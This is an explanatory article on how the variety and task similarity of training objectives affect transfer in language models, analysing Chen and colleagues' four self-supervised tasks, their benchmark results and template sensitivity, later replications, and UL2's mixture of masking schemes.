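# How the diversity and task similarity of training objectives affect transfer to new tasks in language models

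## Objectives, tasks and transfer: what the experiments measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each word that might fill a given place. To train one, developers choose a quantity to improve, called the training objective, and a program adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, often billions of them) in small steps to improve it. For most models, the objective is some measure of how well they guess missing words. People use the models for other tasks, such as translating a letter or answering questions about a passage. Transfer is the change in performance on one task that results from training on others.

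Researchers do not yet know what makes transfer succeed. The most important factor may be the variety of the training tasks, their similarity to the new task, or the amount of data. Their effects are hard to separate, mainly because changing one factor usually changes the others.

### From raw text to a usable model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) lists pretraining runs from 0.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3. The objective is self-supervised, meaning the correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label it by hand.

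In next-token prediction, a language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. If each word in "The early bird catches the worm" is one token, the model predicts "early" from "The", then "bird" from "The early", and so on up to "worm", making five predictions in total. The loss for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. For "worm", the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, 2.30 if it was 0.1, and 0 if it was 1. Training lowers the sum of these losses over the whole collection of text.

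Masked-word prediction hides words anywhere in a sentence, as in "The ___ bird catches the ___". The model has to recover "early" and "worm" and can use the words on both sides of each gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a widely used model, this way. They picked 15% of the tokens at random for prediction. They replaced most of these with a blank, but swapped one in ten of these for a random word and left one in ten unchanged, because the blank never appears in later use and a model trained only on blanks would be badly prepared for that.

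The two objectives give a model different practice on the same sentence. A next-token model can use "early" to predict "worm", but a masked-word model with both words hidden has to guess each one separately. The masked-word model can use "bird catches" to recover "early", which a next-token model has to guess from "The" alone. Training on several objectives at once goes back at least to BERT, which learned to predict masked words and to decide whether one passage followed another in the source document.

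Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of a particular task, usually with answers that people have supplied. For example, a developer who wants to sort customer reviews collects some labelled "positive", "negative" or "neutral" and adjusts the model's weights until it gives the right labels. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. This is far less data than pretraining uses, but each new task needs its own dataset.

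Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks together, with each example written as an instruction and a desired answer. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. A translation example, for instance, might begin with a request to translate the sentence into French. In the version that Xiao and Zhu describe, the loss covers only the answer. Researchers hope the model will then follow instructions for tasks that none of the datasets cover.

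Prompting with examples leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user puts a few solved cases into the prompt (the model's input text) and adds an unsolved one. For the review task, the prompt might contain a cheerful remark about the weather labelled "positive", a complaint about traffic labelled "negative", and a new sentence with no label. The model's continuation of the text is its answer. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning. They leave open whether the model learns the task from the examples or only recognises a pattern from pretraining.

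### Scoring transfer

The tasks in the training are the source tasks, and the task on which researchers measure the effect is the target task. Then:

transfer = score on the target after training on the sources − score on the target before

If a model answers 50% of the target questions correctly before the training and 54% after it, transfer is 4 percentage points. If the score instead drops to 47%, transfer is −3 points, which researchers call negative transfer.

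A model's score before the new training is an imperfect baseline, because any extra training gives the model more text and computation, which alone could raise the score. A better baseline is a model given a similar amount of additional ordinary training. For example, Chen, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Improving In-Context Few-Shot Learning via Self-Supervised Training*, gave one comparison model further next-token prediction on the documents from which they had built their new training tasks.

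Experiments commonly measure performance on the target task in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples. In a few-shot test, it contains some solved examples; Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100, as many as fit in GPT-3's input. The third way is to fine-tune the model on the target task before testing it. Models with and without source training get the same fine-tuning, and transfer is the difference between their scores.

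A gain on one of these tests may not appear on another, so a transfer score is hard to interpret without knowing which type of test produced it. Suppose source training only taught a model to reply with a bare label instead of whole sentences that the scoring program marked wrong. Its zero-shot score would jump, but its few-shot score would hardly change because the solved examples in the prompt already show the format. Fine-tuning on the target task would probably erase the gain. Brown and colleagues concede that some zero-shot tests are "unfairly hard" because even a person may not know from the instruction alone what form the answer should take.

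A transfer score also means little without a rule for what counts as a new task. Under a loose rule, a task is new if its own dataset was left out of training, so a model could train on nine sets of film reviews and be tested on a tenth. Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule. They sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and, for each cluster they tested, trained a separate model without any of that cluster's datasets. For natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed the paraphrase datasets because they considered paraphrase too similar. The test therefore depends on a judgement about similarity made before anything is measured, and scores under the two rules are not comparable.

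### Three explanations

The candidate explanations for successful transfer are these:

- More objectives, and more varied ones. A model that has to do many different things cannot get by on tricks that suit only one of them, so training pushes it towards skills of wider use.
- Closer resemblance to the target. What helps is practice on tasks that share the target's content, answer format or required skill, and the rest of the mixture contributes little or does harm.
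- More data. Each additional example improves the model somewhat, and it matters much less which task the example belongs to.

All of them could be partly right, in which case the dispute is about proportions.

Experiments need to separate two meanings of "more varied" training. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the literature uses "task diversity" both for the number of tasks of a single kind, such as fitting many straight lines with different slopes, and for the number of different kinds, such as fitting straight lines and other types of curve. Below, "task count" means the number of tasks in a mixture, and "task diversity" means how much they differ in what they require. A thousand datasets of product reviews would have a high count and low diversity. The two can vary independently, at least with artificial tasks. *When can in-context learning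 generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 models covering every combination of ten task counts, from 4 to 2,048, and twelve settings of an angle that controls how far apart the tasks lie.

Such a grid is much harder to build with natural language tasks, and a limited budget of training examples also complicates the comparison. Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 1,000,000 training examples and wants to know whether 1,000 tasks are better than 10.

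| Mixture | Tasks | Examples per task | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few tasks | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tasks, same total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Many tasks, same examples per task | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* that when the number of tasks changes, an experimenter can hold constant either the training steps or the examples per task, but not both. If a 10-task mixture and a 1,000-task mixture each get 1,000,000 examples in total and the 1,000-task mixture does worse, the cause may be that 1,000 examples per task were too few to learn any of the tasks properly. If both mixtures get 100,000 examples per task and the 1,000-task mixture does better, the cause may be that it had a hundred times as much data. The informative outcome is for the mixture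 with more tasks to do better at a fixed total, because it does so despite having fewer examples of each task.

Even that outcome has an alternative explanation, because a larger set of tasks is more likely to contain one that resembles the target. Suppose each task independently has a 1% chance of being closely related to the target. A set of ten tasks then has just under a 10% chance of including at least one related task (1 − 0.99^10), while a set of 1,000 has a chance above 99.99%. The larger mixture might do better because of the ten or so related tasks, with the other 990 or so contributing nothing.

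### Diminishing returns

How much an experimenter loses by spreading a budget thinly depends on how quickly extra data stops helping. A common way to describe this is a power law:

loss = E + A·D^(−b)

Here D is the amount of training data, A and b are positive constants fitted to measurements, and E is the part of the loss that more data cannot remove. The form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which also includes a term for model size. At a fixed size that term is constant, so it can be included in E. Part of E reflects the text itself, since even someone who has read a great deal cannot predict every next word of a book.

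Only the removable part of the loss, A·D^(−b), depends on the amount of data. With b = 0.3, ten times the data multiplies it by 10^(−0.3), or about half. If E is 2 and the removable part is 1.0 at a million examples, the total loss falls from 3.0 to 2.5 at ten million examples and to 2.25 at a hundred million. The first halving takes 9 million additional examples, and the second takes 90 million.

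The exponent 0.3 is illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted 0.28 for pretraining data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data points recovered from a published figure and got about 0.37. With ten times as much data, 52% of the removable loss would remain under the lower exponent and 43% under the higher one. Extrapolating far outside the measured range is riskier still. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed a case in which two nearly equally good fits of this formula disagreed there by a factor of about 75 on the computation needed to reach a given loss. These exponents describe loss on next-token prediction. Accuracy on a target task may follow a different curve, which could flatten early if the source data has little to do with the target.

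The formula is still a useful rough guide to dividing a fixed number of examples among tasks. If the other tasks in the mixture do not help, cutting a task from 100,000 examples to 1,000 multiplies its removable loss by 100^0.3, or about four, while cutting it to 50,000 raises that loss by only 23%. Doubling the number of tasks therefore raises the loss on each task fairly little, but multiplying it by a hundred raises it a lot, and variety improves scores only if its benefit outweighs that increase.

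Diminishing returns also make it harder to separate the effect of variety from the effect of related tasks. If each task has a 1% chance of being closely related to the target, both million-example mixtures contain an average of 10,000 related examples. The 10-task mixture has none about nine times in ten and 100,000 or more the rest of the time, while the 1,000-task mixture has close to 10,000 almost every time. Since the first 10,000 related examples help far more than the next 90,000, the larger mixture should transfer better on average even if variety itself had no effect. To rule this out, an experimenter has to keep the number of tasks fixed and vary whether related tasks are included.

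## Four self-supervised tasks before few-shot prompting

Pretraining prepares a model only indirectly for few-shot prompting, because ordinary documents seldom contain a series of solved problems of one kind. Chen and colleagues at Meta AI tried to close this gap by adding a training stage between pretraining and prompting, in which the model practised four tasks that a program had generated from plain text. Earlier researchers had added such a stage, but they mostly used datasets that people had labelled.

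The study appeared in a July 2022 conference paper by Chen and colleagues. Its models are small by current standards, but it is still useful because it tests the amount of data, the set of tasks and the format of the tasks in separate experiments. Chen and colleagues concluded that all three matter, though the results support some parts of that conclusion much better than others.

### One passage, four tasks

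For each training example, a program picks three or more consecutive sentences from a document and applies a fixed rule to turn them into an input and a correct output. Take this invented passage:

> The ferry leaves the island at noon. It carries mail and a few passengers. In winter, fog can keep it in the harbour.

The rules could turn it into any of these examples:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
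|---|---|---|
| Next sentence generation | The ferry leaves the island at noon. It carries mail and a few passengers. | In winter, fog can keep it in the harbour. |
| Masked word prediction | The ferry leaves the ___ at noon. It carries ___ and a few passengers. In winter, fog can keep it in the harbour. | island, mail |
| Last phrase prediction (open) | The first two sentences, then the question "In winter, fog can keep it in?" | the harbour |
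| Last phrase prediction (true or false) | The same text and question, then the proposed answer "the orchestra" | False |
| Classification | In winter, fog can keep it in the harbour. The ferry leaves the island at noon. It carries mail and a few passengers. | The label that stands for "shuffled" |

Next sentence generation is close to ordinary pretraining, except that only the final sentence counts towards the loss. Masked word prediction hides between 1 and 20 words. The model still reads from left to right, but the passage with its gaps comes before the answer, so it can use the words on both sides of a gap.

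For last phrase prediction, the program finds the last function word (a small grammatical word such as "the", "of" or "can") in the final sentence and cuts the sentence there. For wrong answers, it uses phrases from elsewhere that begin with the same function word, so the model can't reject them on grammar alone. For the ferry passage, a wrong answer could be "the orchestra" but not "by train".

In the classification task, the input can be a passage in its original order, a shuffled passage, a passage from a different document, or one in which half the sentences come from another document. Each group of examples contains original passages and one or two of the other kinds, and the program assigns labels to the kinds at random. "True" might stand for original passages in one group and shuffled ones in the next. The model can learn what a label means only by comparing the new passage with the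 solved examples before it, which none of the other three tasks requires.

Chen and colleagues build each training instance by joining random examples of a single task until the text reaches 2,048 tokens. Instances average 3.5 to 7.2 examples, depending on the source of the text. The loss covers only the outputs. The model produces the first output with no solved examples before it, the second with one, and so on. Each instance therefore has the same format as a few-shot prompt, and the model practices using solved examples as well as doing the task itself.

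### The models and the benchmarks

The new training stage started from two next-token models that Meta researchers had already pretrained, with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters (weights). Its text came from 100,000 documents in each of three groups (books and Wikipedia, news, and web pages), plus 10,000 longer stories. These documents were turned into about 1 million training instances, 250,000 for each task. Training the larger model took roughly three days on two graphics processors, far less computation than pretraining.

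One benchmark was SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *SuperGLUE*. Chen and colleagues used five of them:

- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each with a paragraph from Wikipedia that contains the answer.
- MultiRC gives a paragraph, a question and a list of candidate answers, and the model must mark each candidate true or false.
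- COPA gives a sentence and two possible causes or effects, one of them more plausible.
- RTE and CB are natural language inference tasks. RTE has two labels and CB has three.

For these, the researchers took whichever possible answer the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not have to write anything. They repeated each test five times with different random seeds and chose the solved examples in the prompt at random.

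The other benchmark, Natural-Instructions, requires written answers. The test set had eight tasks in four categories: writing questions, answering questions, making small changes to a sentence, and "verification" (here, picking out certain words). With 100 examples per task, each model was scored on 800 answers. The measure was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order.

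Besides the untouched model and the one with extra next-token prediction, two comparison models were trained on human-labelled data. One was trained on tasks outside the test group. For SuperGLUE, this meant training on inference tasks to test question answering, and vice versa. For Natural-Instructions, it meant training on eight other tasks from the same collection. The other model was trained directly on the target tasks and gives a rough upper limit on performance.

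### A modest gain, mostly from two tasks

These are the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Where a task has two measures, as MultiRC and CB do, the table shows their mean.

| Target | Untouched | Extra next-token training | Other human-labelled tasks | Four self-supervised tasks | Target tasks themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 48.6 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 61.7 | 77.1 |
| MultiRC | 29.6 | 29.9 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 49.6 |
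| COPA | 83.4 | 82.6 | 76.2 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| RTE | 51.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 68.1 |
| CB | 45.4 | 43.5 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 69.8 |
| **SuperGLUE average** | 51.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 69.9 |
| **Natural-Instructions average** | 43.8 | 43.7 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 70.4 |

Training on the four tasks raised the SuperGLUE average by 3.8 points and the Natural-Instructions average by 1.7. Extra next-token prediction on the same documents changed neither average, so more text and computation probably do not explain the gains. Training on other human-labelled tasks lowered both averages.

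BoolQ accounts for about two-thirds of the SuperGLUE gain, and BoolQ and MultiRC together account for about nine-tenths. Scores on COPA, RTE and CB rose by about a point or less. The gains on COPA and CB are within the spread between the five repetitions, and the gain on RTE is close to it.

Most of the model's 13-point gain on BoolQ could also have come from answering "yes" more often, without understanding the passages any better. The trained model scored 61.7, up from below 50 before the additional training, but Wang and colleagues report that a program that always gives the most common answer scores 62.3. On MultiRC's main measure, F1, which combines the share of true answers a model finds with the share of its "true" verdicts that are right, the same program scores 61.1 and the trained model scored 62.1. The comparison is slightly inexact because the program's scores come from the test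 sets and the model's from the development sets.

MultiRC's stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model marks every candidate answer correctly. The trained model scored 5.2 on it, far above the 0.3 of a program that always gives the same answer, so it was not just repeating one label. But the model without this training scored 5.5, so training improved only the score that goes up when a model answers "true" more often. Counting how often each model chose each label would show how much of that gain is real comprehension.

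The smaller model's SuperGLUE average rose from 48.4 to 51.0. On Natural-Instructions, the four tasks raised its average from 28.6 to 30.0, but training on other human-labelled tasks did better, at 32.9. The same four tasks also produced strong negative transfer on one category and strong positive transfer on another. The smaller model's score for writing questions halved, from 33.7 to 16.9, while its score for small changes to a sentence rose from 53.0 to 70.1.

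Combining the self-supervised tasks with the human-labelled ones gave the best Natural-Instructions averages for both the small model (34.4) and the large one (46.9). Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds of training complement each other. That seems fair, although nobody measured how much these averages vary between runs.

Some sample answers suggest what changed. In one case, the models had to name the school in a passage about a musician who won a scholarship to the Royal Academy of Music. The large model without the extra training answered "Oliver", a name from one of the solved examples, while the trained model gave the school's name. In another case, about a critic of pop punk, both models were wrong, but the trained model's answer described people who criticise the music. These are a few selected cases, so they are only weak evidence for the result.

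### Data: gains that level off

To test the effect of data quantity, Chen and colleagues trained on 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 200% of the original number of examples, keeping the same four tasks in the same proportions. Training on 1% of the data lowered the scores. The gains became clearer as the data grew, began to flatten at around the full amount, and did not increase when the data doubled. The researchers present this as a rough trend, not an estimate of how much data the tasks need.

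The human-labelled training used about as much data as 1% of the self-supervised set, and at that size both kinds of training made the models worse. The advantage of the self-supervised tasks at 1.3 billion parameters may therefore come mainly from quantity, since a program can produce a hundred times as many examples without human labelling. The advantage is not evidence that a self-supervised example improves a model more than a human-labelled one.

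Chen and colleagues attribute the flattening to the models' pretraining, which had included the underlying text. A model already trained on the text needs relatively few examples to learn what the four tasks require, and more examples from the same source add little.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out two others. The tasks may be quick to learn because each follows a fixed rule, in which case fresh text would not help either. Instruction-tuning studies have found a similar saturation in the number of examples per task with human-written data. Or the models may have kept improving at the four tasks in ways that no longer helped with BoolQ or question writing. Scores on both benchmarks could still have risen, since training on the target tasks brought the large model to about 70 on each. A simple test of the researchers' explanation would be to build the same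 tasks from text the model had never seen.

### Objectives: which ones matter more than how many

Chen and colleagues then added two more self-supervised tasks. In denoising autoencoding, the model reconstructs randomly corrupted sentences. In gap sentence generation, it recovers a missing sentence. With these tasks added, the small model's SuperGLUE score went from 51.0 to 50.9 and the large model's stayed at 55.6. The researchers conclude that the new tasks did not help, probably because they resemble tasks already in the mixture. For example, recovering a missing sentence requires much the same kind of inference as recovering a missing word.

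The Natural-Instructions scores fit this conclusion less well. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (Chen, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, reports that the large model's score again hardly changed, going from 45.5 to 45.4, but the small model's rose from 30.0 to 31.7. This 1.7-point gain is larger than the 1.4 points the small model gained from the original four tasks, and equal to what the large model gained from them on this benchmark. It is hard to see why a gain of this size should count when four tasks are added but not when two are.

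Experiments that remove tasks give better evidence on how the number of tasks affects transfer. The next table covers the 125-million-parameter model, trained either on one task alone or on the other three.

| Task | SuperGLUE, this task alone | SuperGLUE, without this task | Natural-Instructions, this task alone | Natural-Instructions, without this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence generation | 46.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 | 22.7 |
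| Masked word prediction | 45.4 | 50.9 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Last phrase prediction | 47.4 | 50.0 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Classification | 47.9 | 49.2 | 3.1 | 28.9 |

Without the self-supervised training, the small model scored 46.2 on SuperGLUE with the same prompts, and 28.6 on Natural-Instructions. After training on all four tasks, it scored 51.0 and 30.0.

Every model in the "without" columns was trained on three tasks, but their scores differed widely. On SuperGLUE, dropping masked word prediction lowered the score by 0.1 points, and dropping classification lowered it by 1.8. On Natural-Instructions, dropping next sentence generation lowered the score by 7.3 points, to well below the model's starting point, while dropping any other task lowered it by between 0.5 and 1.1. The number of tasks cannot explain these differences. If each task contributed the same 250,000 instances, the amount of data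 cannot explain them either, because each model would have lost a quarter of its training data.

Chen and colleagues think that classification matters because it is the only task that requires comparing examples, and that next sentence generation matters because it is the only one that outputs a whole sentence. This fits the idea that diversity helps and the number of tasks alone does not, since each of the two adds something the rest of the mixture lacks. It fits about equally well with the idea that similarity to the target helps, since classification resembles SuperGLUE, which consists of choosing between labels or options, and next sentence generation resembles Natural-Instructions, which consists of writing text. One could also ask whether the masking schemes mixed in UL2, another pretraining method, are different enough to count as separate objectives.

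The single-task results are stronger evidence for variety. On Natural-Instructions, training on any one task lowered the small model's score. Next sentence generation lowered it least, by 0.4 points, and classification lowered it most, from 28.6 to 3.1. Presumably a model trained only to choose labels keeps producing them when the task requires a sentence. But training on all four tasks together raised the score. On SuperGLUE, the changes from the individual tasks add up to a gain of 2.8 points, while the mixture gained 4.8.

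The mixture therefore did something that none of the four tasks did alone. The obvious explanation is that each task kept the model from specialising too narrowly in the others, which fits the view that variety drives transfer. The main caveat is that the mixture probably also had four times as much data as each single task, which could explain part of the difference on SuperGLUE. Extra data is a less likely explanation for Natural-Instructions, because more practice at choosing labels is unlikely to have fixed the classification model.

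### Similarity, and the problem of format

Chen and colleagues also attribute part of the gain to similarity between the training tasks and the target tasks, because individual training tasks helped particular targets. For example, next sentence generation helped COPA, and classification helped MultiRC and CB.

Some of these links hold up in the scores for each target, but one does not. Classification alone raised the small model's CB score from 38.3 to 48.1, higher than the 44.9 of the full mixture, and removing classification from the mixture lowered it to 39.0. Next sentence generation alone raised the COPA score by only 1 point, or one question in a hundred, but removing it from the mixture lowered the score by 4.9 points. On MultiRC, however, classification alone added just 0.2 points. The task that helped was last phrase prediction, which added 2.9 points on its own, and removing it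 from the mixture lowered the score by 3.1.

The researchers saw which scores rose, then looked for a resemblance between tasks that could explain the gains. They did not measure similarity. Four training tasks and five targets make twenty pairs, and most pairs of language tasks have something in common, so a resemblance is easy to find. A proper test would rank the pairs by similarity first, then check whether the ranking predicts the gains.

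Even if the links are real, they could come from the layout of the prompts rather than the skills involved. Chen and colleagues had rewritten the SuperGLUE templates, the fixed wording that surrounds each question, to look more like their training tasks. Each link that holds up is between a training task and a target with a matching layout or matching labels. The new BoolQ template presents the question with the proposed answer "True" and the model supplies a label, as in the true-or-false version of last phrase prediction. The MultiRC template copies the same task. The CB template ends by asking "true, false, or neither?", and "True", "False" and "Neither" were among the label sets for classification. In the COPA template, a sentence is followed by its continuation, as in next sentence generation.

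The researchers tested how much the templates mattered by going back to the ones from the GPT-3 study.

| SuperGLUE average | GPT-3's templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| 125M, untouched | 48.4 | 46.2 |
| 125M, four tasks | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| 1.3B, untouched | 51.8 | 50.7 |
| 1.3B, four tasks | 51.1 | 55.6 |

With GPT-3's templates, the trained models scored slightly below the original models at both sizes, so the whole SuperGLUE gain depends on prompts that match the training format. This may not matter much to people using the method, who can choose their own prompts, but it seriously limits the result as evidence of transfer to new tasks. A model that had learned a general skill should keep at least some of the benefit when the wording changes.

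To test whether the models had learned only the format, Chen and colleagues repeated the training with the same layout but random answers, using a random sentence in next sentence generation and a random label in the true-or-false tasks. These models did much worse than the untouched ones, so familiarity with the layout was not enough to produce the improvement. The large model scored 42.5 on SuperGLUE, against 50.7 for the untouched model with the same templates, and 31.5 on Natural-Instructions, against 43.8. The small model lost 8.0 and 9.5 points, respectively.

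This rules out the simplest version of the format explanation, but the test is harsher than necessary. Random answers remove the useful content from the training and also teach the model that the output is unrelated to the input, which is harmful for any target task. The drop below the baseline shows that this did damage, but not how much a model would gain from the format alone if the training did no harm. The test therefore cannot divide the original gain between format and content. Together, the two tests suggest that the method needed both correct answers and a matching format on SuperGLUE.

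Another comparison suggests that the models did learn to make better use of solved examples. The table shows average SuperGLUE scores with the new templates for different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

| Solved examples in the prompt | 125M, untouched | 125M, four tasks | 1.3B, untouched | 1.3B, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 44.3 | 49.5 | 49.9 |
| One | 42.6 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 50.8 |
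| Several | 46.2 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 55.6 |

The training added almost 5 points to both models' scores when the prompt included several solved examples, but without examples it did not help the large model and harmed the small one. If the models had merely become used to the new templates, they should have improved without examples too. The gap between the two settings is probably the best evidence for Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the training improved in-context learning. It does not show what the models learned from the examples, however. Noticing which label is most common in them would help on BoolQ, but most people would not call that learning the task.

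The study's findings are fairly narrow. In two models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, a short stage of self-supervised training raised few-shot scores in a way that extra next-token training did not, provided the SuperGLUE prompts followed the training format. The choice of tasks also mattered more than their number. The claims about diversity and similarity are interpretations of these results, and no experiment varied either one while holding the other fixed. The models were small even for 2022, two years after the release of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The findings may not carry over to much larger models or to models with extensive instruction tuning.

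### Later tests of similar tasks

A year later, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained the 770-million-parameter GPT-2 on the four tasks as a baseline for their own method in *Pre-Training to Learn in Context*, and it performed worse than the original model. With four solved examples in the prompt, it averaged 51.4 over seven text classification datasets, against 55.2 for the original model and 57.2 for one with extra next-token training. The order was the same with eight solved examples. On 105 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a larger successor to Natural-Instructions, training on the four tasks lowered the average ROUGE-L score from 34.3 to 30.5.

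Gu and colleagues suspect that the classification task caused the failure, because its only labels were "True" and "False", which biased the model's output. The original study used a wider set of labels, so their version may have been narrower than the one they meant to reproduce. As they would expect, the score for sorting news by topic, where the answers are phrases such as "Science and technology", fell from 67.5 to 50.3. But their classification prompts also had a different layout from the training examples, and the template test had shown that the gain disappears when the layouts differ. Either or both could have caused the failure. Researchers who propose a new method also have less reason to tune the older one carefully.

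Gu and colleagues' own method also strings together examples of one task, but draws them from ordinary text instead of artificial tasks. They searched for paragraphs that seemed to involve the same implicit task, such as expressing an opinion or giving a footballer's biography, joined them, and trained the model with plain next-token prediction. This raised the classification average from 55.2 to 64.4 and the Super-NaturalInstructions average from 34.3 to 37.6. When they joined paragraphs at random instead, the averages were 56.7 and 29.3. This is a fairer control than random answers because it still uses real text and changes only the grouping. The results suggest that models benefit from seeing related examples side by side, and that the examples need not follow a few fixed rules.

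Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026) put 14 rule-based tasks into pretraining itself in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*. The tasks included correcting typing errors, restoring the order of sentences and filling in a missing middle passage. The researchers trained models of 500 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens in total, so the tasks replaced ordinary text or repeated readings of it. The 2022 study did not include a fixed-budget test of this kind.

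The main target was BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. The mixture raised the average BLiMP score by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all four comparisons, which covered two model sizes and two ways of supplying the text. On general benchmarks of reading, common sense and word prediction, the average changes ranged from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 1.38. The smaller differences are uncertain because each configuration had only one training run, but BLiMP improved more than the general benchmarks in every comparison. The clear gains were therefore in grammar, and many of the training tasks exercise spelling, word order and sentence structure.

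Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained models on each task separately, with 25 billion tokens each. Nine of the 14 tasks gave better scores on the grammar benchmark than ordinary text did, but restoring missing spaces between words lowered scores by up to 33 points on the part of the benchmark that tests word forms. The full mixture did better than most of the single-task models, but not all. As in the 2022 study, a task that was harmful alone did not ruin the mixture, and much of the benefit may have come from a few tasks.

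## Mixing masking schemes in pretraining: UL2

*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to build variety into the pretraining objective itself, instead of adding a stage of exercises afterwards as Chen and colleagues did. The researchers wanted to address a practical problem, which was that the best pretrained model to use depended on the task. Models trained to fill gaps, such as Google's T5, tended to do best after fine-tuning, while models trained on next-token prediction, such as GPT-3, were better at responding to prompts. The researchers conjectured that one model could do both if its pretraining contained a diverse set of problems.

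### Seven settings of one function

All of these problems come from a single masking function with three settings. The mean span length μ is the average number of tokens it hides in a row, the corruption rate r is the share of the text it hides, and n is the number of hidden spans, which is roughly rL/μ for a text of L tokens. The function replaces each span with a marker, and the model has to write out each marker followed by the missing tokens. Only this output counts towards the loss.

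On a text of 512 tokens, the seven settings in UL2 work out roughly as follows:

| Type | Mean span length | Share hidden | Tokens hidden | Spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 3 | 15% | 77 | 26 |
| Regular | 8 | 15% | 77 | 10 |
| Extreme | 3 | 50% | 256 | 85 |
| Extreme | 8 | 50% | 256 | 32 |
| Extreme | 64 | 15% | 77 | 1 |
| Extreme | 64 | 50% | 256 | 4 |
| Sequential | 128 | 25% | 128 | 1, at the end |

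A model can often fill a three-token gap from the words on either side. A 64-token gap is two or three sentences long, so the model has to compose them. In sequential masking, also called prefix prediction, the model sees the beginning of a text and writes the rest. Hiding the whole text as one span (μ = L, r = 1, n = 1) would be very close to next-token prediction, which UL2 leaves out as a special case of the sequential type. Google (2022) explained that mixing tasks lets the strengths of some offset the weaknesses of others.

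The first two rows are near-duplicates, while the first and last require the model to do quite different things. UL2 is therefore useful for distinguishing the number of tasks from their diversity.

Each pretraining input also begins with a marker for its type (regular, extreme or sequential). A user can later put one of these markers in a prompt to switch the model into that mode. Tay and colleagues tested this after 7 billion tokens of pretraining, in a one-shot test (one solved example in the prompt). The choice of marker hardly mattered on SuperGLUE, where scores were 38.5 to 38.7 with a marker and 38.3 without one. On XSum, a news summarisation task, the ROUGE-L score was 11.1 with the regular marker, 10.0 with the sequential one, 7.6 with the extreme one and 10.8 with none. This is not the order one would expect from task similarity, since writing a summary seems closer to composing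 long missing passages than to filling three-token gaps.

### The comparison at 32 billion tokens

For the main comparison, the researchers pretrained small models on about 32 billion tokens each, using a different objective for each model, and repeated this for two architectures. The decoder-only models had 167 million parameters and, like GPT-3, handled input and output in one network. The encoder-decoder models, like T5, used one network to read the input and another to write the output. They had 335 million parameters but took about the same compute to run.

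They tested every model on SuperGLUE, XSum, a dialogue task and a task of describing tables in words, both after fine-tuning and one-shot. A ninth score measured how well the model predicted ordinary text. These are some of the results for the encoder-decoder models, with the overall gain measured against T5's objective:

| Objective | Objectives or schemes | SuperGLUE, fine-tuned | SuperGLUE, one-shot | XSum, one-shot | Dialogue, one-shot | Tables, one-shot | Overall gain |
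|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix prediction | 1 | 69.3 | 38.2 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 16.7% |
| Regular masking (T5) | 1 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Regular masking and next-token | 2 | 72.5 | 39.7 | 5.1 | 8.7 | 7.3 | 28.3% |
| UniLM | 3 | 71.1 | 39.9 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 19.8% |
| UL2 | 7 | 73.1 | 41.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 43.6% |

UL2 mixes the most schemes and has the highest overall score, but the ranking below it does not follow the number of schemes. UniLM, an older recipe, mixes next-token, prefix and masked-word prediction, yet it scored below the mixture of two objectives overall, on fine-tuned SuperGLUE, and on the dialogue and table tasks.

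Among the decoder-only models, prefix prediction alone gained 21.4% over next-token prediction, about as much as UniLM (21.0%) and more than the two-objective mixture (15.8%). UL2 gained 45.7%. It is uncertain whether UniLM gained more than the two-objective mixture, because the paper's prose instead gives 9.4% for UniLM and 16.1% for the two-objective mixture.

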